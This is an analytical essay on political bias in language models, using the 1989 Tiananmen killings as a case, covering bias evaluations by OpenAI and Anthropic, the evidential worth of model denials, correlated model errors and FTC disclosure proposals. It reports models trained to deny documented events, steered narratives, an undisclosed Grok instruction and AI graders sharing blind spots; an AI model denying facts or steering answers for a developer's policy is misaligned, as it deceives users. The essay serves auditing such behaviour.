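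Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. A language model can easily do this by answering that a claim is probably true and explaining why. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on "80 percent" already means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is.

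Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. They had to make those judgements before anyone had a probability to report, so they couldn't have left them to readers. Gregor Betz (2013) defended the value-free ideal by recommending that scientists make weaker claims. A scientist who can't establish an exact figure can often establish a range beyond reasonable doubt. That is good advice for a model too, though a range can become too wide to be useful.

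In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas also set a limit that is important for political policies, arguing that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but may never take the place of evidence. Someone may check a claim more carefully because a mistake would cause harm, but may not conclude that the claim is false because they want it to be.

### June 1989 in five parts

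These arguments apply to different parts of an account, so it helps to take one apart.

| Part of the account | In the case of June 1989 | What evidence can correct | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Troops shot civilians on the night of 3–4 June | A false date, place or denial | How much doubt to mention |
| What to include | Civilian deaths, soldiers' deaths, the protesters' demands | An omission that leaves readers with a false belief | Where the story starts and how much space each part gets |
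| Labels | "Massacre", "crackdown", "riot", "disturbance" | A label that implies something false | Which of the accurate labels to use |
| Weight given to sources | Official figures, relatives' lists, diplomatic cables | Trust in a source with no access or a bad record | How far to trust a source that nobody can test |
| Verdict | Indefensible, or necessary for stability | False factual premises | The moral premise |

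The death toll involves several of these parts at once. The Chinese government acknowledged roughly 200 to 300 deaths, including soldiers. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have identified more than 200 of the dead by name. A British diplomatic cable, released in 2017, put the civilian toll at 10,000 or more, based on second-hand information. The list of names sets a minimum, because people can check each name separately, but it can't set a maximum. An account that gives the toll as "hundreds, possibly thousands" is defensible, and so is one that gives the competing figures and their origins, but an account in which nobody died is false.

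Deciding what to include is harder, because a misleading account can consist entirely of true sentences. Crowds did burn army vehicles and kill soldiers, and the army did control Tiananmen Square by the morning of 4 June. A reader who learned only that would think the army had put down a violent revolt and harmed few civilians. A tester can still detect this kind of failure by asking people who have read the account how many civilians the army killed. If their answers are badly wrong, the account has misled them. The same test would expose much of the narrative steering in recent Chinese models.

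No such test could determine whether the story should begin with the death of the reformer Hu Yaobang that April, which brought the students into the square, or with years of inflation and corruption. Both beginnings are accurate, but they make somewhat different people look responsible.

Labels often contain factual claims. The Chinese government at first called the 1989 Tiananmen protests a "counter-revolutionary riot", which implies that the participants rioted to overthrow the socialist system. Most of them had marched peacefully for weeks and asked for talks, a freer press and action against corruption, which is strong evidence against that label. This evidence doesn't rule out "massacre", "killings" or "crackdown", which differ mainly in tone.

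Defenders of the government's decision say it gave China the stability it needed to grow rich. They are partly making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, on which there is some weak evidence. They are also judging that growth could justify the deaths, and historical records cannot settle whether it could.

Removing a developer's policy can therefore correct the false claims and the worst omissions, provided the model has the facts. The remaining choices still have to be made, and they depend on the model's training text or on how a company retrained it.

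### When training for truth produced a political lean

A developer might hope to avoid these choices by training a model only on truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using *reward models*, which score candidate answers during post-training so that the main model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to score true statements above false ones. They trained each size separately on science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The 12 resulting kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

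Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further. Before training, the researchers had searched the material for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others. They also tested whether a crude model based only on short runs of words would lean the same way, which would have suggested that writing style was the cause. It did with the everyday facts but not with the other three collections, and the researchers did not settle on a cause.

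The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that truth-trained models lean left because the left is correct more often. The models showed no measurable extra lean on climate change, where scientific evidence most clearly favours one side's usual claims. They leaned furthest left on labour unions, and they leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Those disputes are largely about what governments should do, which scientific facts alone can't settle.

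The political statements may be part of the explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair and could have made one side sound more like textbook facts. The Pythia models are also small and now old, and Fulay and colleagues studied only reward models, so their result is a warning about one training method, not a measurement of today's chatbots.

In later work on chatbots, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular ones, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. After a small change to the prompt, users saw many of the models as more neutral and trusted them more. This is useful to a company that wants customers from both parties, but perceived slant depends on the reader. Readers who had grown up with censored news might well rate an accurate account of 1989 as slanted and the official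 one as fair.

If training for truth makes a model lean left, as Fulay and colleagues' result suggests, a developer must decide whether to adjust it until both sides score equally. The adjustment might remove an error or introduce one. The average scores can't show which, so someone has to check the claims individually.

### Settling for an approximation

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers should give up on true neutrality and aim for useful approximations. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can achieve this, partly because the centre of the political spectrum is itself a position and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral, they add, expresses values, such as tolerance, that some political movements reject.

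These reasons are much stronger for opinions than for facts. Fisher and colleagues accept this in practice, since they think a model should simply answer a question about where to vote. They also mention a more modest neutrality that may be possible, in which people agree on a few values, such as tolerance, and then justify political principles without claiming that one way of life is best.

They propose eight approximations of neutrality. For a single answer, the model can refuse, offer related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label its bias. A whole system can treat all users and comparable topics alike, reflect each user's own politics, or come with a public description of its biases. The eighth approximation is to have many systems with different biases for people to choose from.

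Each has a drawback. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". They are too generous to refusal, which they rate as fair to all viewpoints. When a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen, it favours the government that wants silence, as their own argument about inaction implies. They do warn that a system becomes biased if it refuses on only one side. The rule about treating comparable topics alike deals with such refusals better, because a model that discusses the Kent State shootings would also have to discuss Tiananmen.

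Fisher and colleagues also tested four models. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with 75 percent agreement.

Before testing, Fisher and colleagues took 48 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer questions about them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of these questions, which they regarded as too cautious. They had decided which moral questions are settled, and although it is easy to agree with them, a Chinese regulator would draw up a different list.

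### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure even-handedness

Developers have to turn neutrality into something they can score, and OpenAI and Anthropic test for it differently because they start from different aims. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses the term "even-handedness", meaning that Claude should treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

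| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: 100 topics, each asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics |
| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving opinions as its own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Helping one side less fully than the other; separate scores cover refusals and missing counterarguments |
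| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than earlier OpenAI models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

OpenAI's least biased model thus came fifth out of six on Anthropic's test. This may be partly because Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt asking for even-handedness and gave GPT-5 none. The choice of grader probably mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grading of even-handedness 92 percent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. However, two models can agree because they share a blind spot. Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral answer that hadn't done what the user asked.

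OpenAI also reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's ordinary responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, so this figure is little help in judging the answers to political questions. Two other findings are more informative. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI had prepared to illustrate its standard didn't get a perfect score.

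Neither test measures whether an answer is true. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but its scores depend on how similar the two answers in a pair are. If one request asked a model to argue that the army killed civilians in 1989 and the other that it killed nobody, two equally detailed and persuasive essays would score as perfectly even-handed. Anthropic would presumably not include such a pair, since it wants several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But someone has to decide where consensus is lacking, and the Chinese government claims that there is a dispute about 1989. Both companies also designed their tests around American politics, so a good score does not show how a model handles Taiwan.

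OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the general rulebook for its models, has the same problem on a small scale. One example is a request for American SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. Refusing would violate the rules. The recommended answer gives the figures and adds that the differences reflect "a complex interplay of underlying factors", including socioeconomic status and access to good schools. This explanation is reasonable and probably prevents some bad inferences, but the user didn't ask for it, and OpenAI chose which factors to name.

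The rules keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, such as the one in a question about why "nobody" died in 1989. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the rulebook, but a model could pass all of them and still be slanted if the rulebook itself is slanted.

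Critics want incompatible things from these companies. Fortune placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that politicians on both sides have demanded proof that models are unbiased. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that it measures ChatGPT's behavior, such as whether it inflames the user, although the company's stated aim is truth. The objection is a little unfair, because OpenAI's five faults serve as a working definition. But the article is right that a model could avoid all five and still be wrong. A company that tries hard to satisfy every camp also risks the both-sidesism that Fisher and colleagues warn about.

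Anthropic itself says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

### Better and worse accounts without a neutral one

Some accounts are still better than others, just as some flat maps are. No flat map of the world can show all areas and all shapes correctly, so every mapmaker has to choose what to distort. But a map that puts Beijing in Mongolia is wrong whatever projection it uses.

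The philosophers who attacked the value-free ideal still accepted standards for making and using value judgements. Putnam believed that value judgements can be reasonable or mistaken, and that people can argue about them with evidence. Douglas's limit, that values must not take the place of evidence, rules out much developer policy. If a model denies a killing because admitting it would harm the national image, it puts a preference in place of evidence, which is a fault even to someone who shares the preference.

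Readers can also compare two accounts without agreeing on values. If both use the same labels and reach the same verdict, but one corrects a false claim in the other, the corrected one is better for any reader who wants to know what happened. The same is true if one adds a fact that readers need to avoid forming a false belief. This won't rank every pair of accounts, since one might be more complete and the other more careful, but it does rank the two answers about Uyghur detention camps in CTGT's experiment. Evidence of the camps exists, so readers can reject DeepSeek's denial without deciding what they think of the Communist Party.

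## How much one system's answer is worth on a contested fact

Readers who know the evidence can reject a model's false denial of a fact, but people usually ask a model because they don't know it. They have to decide how much the answer alone should change their minds.

Philosophers call what we learn from other people's word *testimony*, and a model's answer is an odd case of it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argued that someone who tells you something gives you more than evidence, because they take responsibility for its being true. A model can't take that responsibility, so its answer is more like a thermometer reading, which is informative only if the thermometer is more likely to show 30 degrees when it is 30 degrees than when it isn't.

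### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Take the odds that an event occurred, and multiply them by how much more likely the model's answer is if it occurred than if it didn't:

odds after = odds before × P(answer if it occurred) / P(answer if it didn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that soldiers killed protesters in some town. The reader asks a candid model, meaning one that follows no policy on the subject, and it denies the killing. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, it would deny a real killing 10 percent of the time and a false rumour 90 percent of the time, so the probability that the killing happened falls from 50 percent to 10 percent.

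Now suppose the developer has trained the model to deny such events, and it does so 95 percent of the time whether or not they happened. A denial is equally likely either way, so it leaves the probability that the event happened at 50 percent, however confident or detailed it sounds.

The reader usually doesn't know whether the policy applies to the model. If there is a 50 percent chance that it does, the model would deny a real killing 52.5 percent of the time (halfway between 10 and 95) and a false rumour 92.5 percent of the time (halfway between 90 and 95). A denial then lowers the probability that the killing happened from 50 percent to about 36 percent, while an admission raises it to about 86 percent (odds of 47.5 to 7.5).

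| What the reader believes about the model | Probability after a denial | Probability after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| It is candid | 10% | 90% |
| It follows the policy | 50% | 50% |
| Either is equally likely | 36% | 86% |

If we suspect that a policy shapes a model's answers, a denial loses most of its value as evidence, but an admission loses very little. A model that follows the policy rarely admits anything, so an admission is a sign that no policy is at work. In this example, an admission lowers the chance that the policy applies from 50 percent to 9 percent, whereas a denial raises it to about 66 percent. Lawyers and historians similarly give extra weight to a statement that harms the person making it. For the same reason, a Chinese model's answer that China violates human rights is better evidence than a denial from the same model would be.

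The example assumes that a model following the policy makes its few admissions at random. Real models may admit true accusations more often than false ones. Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored Qwen model sometimes gave a false answer and sometimes a true one to the same question. If a model following the policy admitted 10 percent of true accusations and only 1 percent of false ones, its admission would be slightly stronger evidence than one from the candid model.

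How much a model's answer should change someone's mind also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Someone who has seen photographs of the bodies and is 99 percent sure of the killing should still be about 92 percent sure after a candid model denies it.

### When an admission proves little

An admission remains strong evidence only if it goes against whatever is influencing the answer. Ozerov found that some models change their answers about China with the language of the question or the country they are supposedly running in. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a question in English makes the model affirm accusations against China 95 percent of the time, whether or not they are true. An affirmation then raises the probability that an accusation is true only from 50 to 64 percent. The answer may also depend on who the model thinks is asking, even if the reader never mentioned a country.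 Ozerov cites research in which changing a model's internal representation of its user, such as the user's level of education, substantially changed its responses.

A retrained model raises the same problem. Perplexity trained R1 1776 to discuss subjects that DeepSeek's R1 avoided, so when R1 1776 describes a massacre, its answer reflects Perplexity's policy. The answer may well be true, but the fact that it contradicts the Chinese government is not additional evidence for it.

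Readers can also easily misjudge what the policy forbids. The Chinese government's own death toll for June 1989 is in the hundreds, so a model that gives a figure in that range isn't contradicting the official count.

An admission is also weaker evidence when it follows repeated questioning. If a model following the policy produces an admission that the event happened 5 percent of the time at random, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. A screenshot of that answer looks like a confession because it leaves out the denials. Leading questions also weaken the evidence, because the model may be repeating an account the user supplied.

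### Why five models are not five witnesses

An obvious way to check one model's answer is to ask several others, but models from different companies may have learned from many of the same pages, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein mocked a more extreme version of this check, imagining someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reported is true.

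In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman worked out when a second opinion counts. Once one witness has spoken, a second adds something only if that witness is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disciples who repeat whatever a guru teaches add nothing, no matter how many there are. But witnesses don't have to be completely independent to be useful, since a disciple who would sometimes notice the guru's mistakes adds a little.

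C. I. Lewis was more optimistic in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He argued that even unreliable witnesses can be convincing together if they independently tell the same detailed story, because they would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood. That argument fails if the witnesses had a common reason to tell the same false story, such as having read the same propaganda.

Statisticians measure the loss with a number called the effective sample size. If the errors of *n* models each have variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

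(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be just as good:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. Adding more models barely helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

For the reader asking about the killing, the difference is enormous. If five independent candid models all denied it, the odds would fall to 1 to 9⁵, or 1 to 59,049. With 1.5 models' worth of evidence, they fall to roughly 1 to 25. (This is only an illustration, because the formula is exact for averages and not for yes-or-no answers.)

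### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent models.

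Choosing models from different developers did very little to make their errors less alike. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and the third most closely correlated was DeepSeek's model and the one from the French company Mistral. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been sensible minority readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

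*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the same tendency in 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The 60 percent figure is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, readers will meet fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

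The problem may be worse on subjects specific to one country. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

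*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, still found that a panel was more accurate than any of its members, even though its 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a much bigger difference than Kohli found. At least for that task, switching to another company's model was more useful than rewording the prompt. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 AI judges, which would make even an unlimited panel worth only 1.4 to 2 independent judges.

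The highest figure is the least convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information. The 0.77 therefore partly reflects how hard the future is to predict.

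None of these studies tested disputed political facts, so their correlations may not apply to them. Chinese and American models probably share fewer errors on subjects covered by Chinese policy, because only the Chinese developers have a legal reason to teach the official account. The models' errors might be more alike than in any of these tests when most web pages describe a dispute from one side.

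### Shared text, copied answers and shared law

Models can make the same mistake because they learned it from the same text, such as the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues studied. Molly Roberts, who co-wrote that study, expects authoritarian governments to rely more on propaganda as they realise it influences AI, according to the newsletter The Gold Report. A successful campaign could affect many companies' models at once, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

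Distillation can spread a mistake between models even when the companies collect different text, as may have happened with Nvidia's Nemotron. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared over 70 models on open-ended requests, and its results hint at more widespread copying. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on other models' output, but they couldn't check because companies keep the details secret.

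*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that Jiang and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that answers were converging. But 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, simply because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In any case, similar advertising copy is poor evidence of shared factual mistakes.

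When developers are subject to the same law, several models' answers can be worth little more than one. Suppose an event has a 50 percent probability of having happened. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the law leads every developer in a country to teach its model to deny the event, and that otherwise the models are candid and make independent mistakes. One denial lowers the probability of the event to 36 percent, and a second lowers it only to 35 percent. After five denials it is back at about 36 percent, because candid models would occasionally disagree, so perfect agreement makes a common policy more likely. If each developer had instead decided separately whether to teach the denial, two denials would have lowered the probability to 24 percent.

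### Checks that a reader can make

Asking the same question in another language can reveal that something other than the evidence is affecting the answer. R1, for example, censored far fewer prompts in Farsi than in Chinese. A difference doesn't show which answer is right, since a model may adjust its answer for English-speaking readers too. Matching answers can still reflect a developer's policy, because the developer can teach the same policy in every language. An auditor should also vary the stated country while keeping the language the same, to separate the effect of country from that of language.

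A reader can test for a double standard by asking the same questions about a similar event in another country. For example, they might ask who fired on the students at Kent State and how many died, then ask the same about Tiananmen. No two events match exactly, though. An American presidential commission investigated the Kent State shootings and published its findings, whereas the Chinese government has never allowed an independent inquiry into 1989, so an honest answer should express less certainty about the Tiananmen death toll. The test also won't detect a model that treats both cases equally badly, or a policy that affects answers about the comparison country.

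Models made under different governments are the most useful additional sources, because their developers have different reasons to mislead. Suppose the Chinese model, which may follow a policy, denies the killing, and an American model that follows no policy and is also right 90 percent of the time affirms it. If neither model followed a policy, their answers would cancel out. Because the Chinese model's denial may come from policy, the probability that the killing happened rises to about 84 percent. If both models affirm the killing, it rises to 98 percent.

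Those figures assume that the models don't share mistakes and that the American developer has no policy of its own. If there is a 50 percent chance that the American model affirms such accusations whether or not they are true, the two conflicting answers leave the reader back at 50 percent. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence if both learned the story from the same newspaper, or if one trained on the other's answers.

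Casademunt and colleagues found that asking a model to assess its own answer worked surprisingly well, especially when they presented the answer as another model's. But this check can't catch a falsehood the model learned as fact. Kim and colleagues saw this problem when they had models grade one another. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

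*Going to the sources* can correct all of these errors, but it takes the most work. The model can help by supplying names, dates and document titles, which the reader should then look up without the model. Ten newspapers reprinting one agency report count as roughly one source, for the same reason that five similar models count as 1.5. For some events, though, the only surviving records come from the government accused of the crime.

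According to The Gold Report, both the Oversight Board's researchers and Waight and colleagues think companies could flag answers that may draw on state-controlled media. This is sensible for chatbots that search the web. It would be harder to apply to what a model learned in training, because a model doesn't keep a record of which pages each claim came from. A flag based on known government websites would also miss the many copies of their content on other sites.

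### What an auditor should count

Refusals are easy to count, but a falling refusal rate can be misleading because Chinese developers have increasingly replaced refusals with approved accounts. Suppose the killing happened, and a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it did. A model that would refuse to discuss it either way leaves that estimate unchanged, and the reader knows the question is still open. If the developer replaces the refusal with a confident denial and the reader takes the model to be candid, the refusal rate falls to zero, but the reader's estimate drops to 10 percent, much further from the truth.

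How refusals are scored can also change a comparison. Vals AI lets visitors to its results treat a refusal as neutral, treat it as fully favourable to China, or exclude it. The choice should matter most for developers such as DeepSeek, whose latest model still refuses often. Mixed answers always score zero, the middle of the scale, so a score near zero could mean that a model is balanced, evasive or inconsistent.

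A better audit would count the important facts that an answer states, omits and contradicts, as Casademunt and colleagues did. People need to check a sample of the scores, because AI graders can all miss the same errors. In CTGT's test of DeepSeek, agreement among the AI judges would have been weak evidence that their scores were accurate if they had not also been compared with human scores.

Audits should also include systems that don't write accounts. Ozerov tested "decision models", which give quick structured outputs for tasks such as classification, and found that they assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. A company could use one to sort news articles or complaints without ever seeing a political statement. Retrained versions also need their own tests. Some versions of Qwen that other developers had retrained leaned less towards China, but the original lean could still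 appear.

### What American buyers and users learn

Disclosure could help readers by telling them whether a policy applies, so that they would know whether to discount a denial.

Federal agencies get only part of what they would need for this. The budget office's memorandum requires them to request documents such as user guides and an acceptable-use policy, but those documents don't have to include how often the model denies true claims or affirms false ones. The memorandum's optional questions are closer to what a buyer should want to know. The documents also go to the agency, so an official or citizen who reads the model's answers may never see them.

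The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a measure for ordinary users that it calls a policy statement (FTC, 2026), though The Gold Report and others have called it a rule. Both of the FTC's commissioners voted for it, and the official notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), invited comments until 31 July. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains, the statement would announce how the FTC intends to apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices, and would not by itself create new legal duties.

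The FTC argues that companies have led customers to expect the best answer a system can give, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal may be deceiving them. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists three such goals: ideological aims, avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure. The last two could cover much ordinary caution. Complying with Chinese political rules also seems to qualify, although the FTC's main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems.

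A company could avoid the charge by telling users about the steering, but a sentence in its terms of service would not be enough. It would have to "clearly and conspicuously dispel the notion" that the system aims to give the best possible answer. The more surprising the steering, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. The FTC accepts that accuracy isn't the only legitimate aim. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, users may also expect a short, clear answer, or may ask for something inaccurate for entertainment.

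Most of the objections concern who decides what is accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Cato Institute warns in its *Public Comment* that the FTC would be making subjective judgements about the best possible output, and points out that the FTC made a similar argument in February 2026 against Apple News over its choice of articles. This objection is serious because a commission that dislikes a model's answers could treat its own view as accurate and the developer's as steering.

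The dispute over Colorado shows how that could happen. The FTC contends that the state's law pushes companies to make their models less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* replies that the FTC is wrong to treat any attempt to correct bias as ideological and inaccurate. Both sides claim to be defending accuracy. Correcting a bias can make a model more accurate if the model was making false predictions about a group, but less accurate if the correction overrides a true prediction, so the effect depends on the particular system.

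Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal doesn't identify one false advertisement or deceived customer. That criticism is fair, but possible cases exist, such as xAI's undisclosed instruction to Grok about sources critical of Elon Musk. Whether that was legally deceptive would depend on what xAI had promised. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, denies that companies have implicitly promised undistorted answers, but it agrees that disclosure can change what users expect. It also supports the FTC's distinction between deliberate steering and errors caused by technical limits.

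A slant that a model absorbed from state media misleads readers just as much as one the developer chose, and the developer may not know the absorbed slant is there. A notice on an American chatbot also wouldn't reach people who download a Chinese model's weights and run them privately.

Developers can voluntarily disclose their rules by publishing guidelines. In its guidelines, for example, OpenAI tells its models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive. The ACLU (2026) cites these guidelines as an example of a developer's editorial decisions about what a model should generate. If the ACLU is right, the government has less power to dictate those decisions, but readers have more reason to want to know about them, as they do with a newspaper's.

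Guidelines describe what a developer intends, but a model may behave differently, as the Oversight Board's tests of political criticism suggest. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that its newer models are less likely to refuse requests without good reason. Outsiders could check this only with the test questions and the results for each country and language. General principles are also little help to a reader with a question about one event. If a short notice said that a model follows official Chinese terminology on Taiwan, that reader would know which answers to discount, whereas a general warning that the model may be steered would cast as much doubt on its answers about chemistry as on those about Taiwan.
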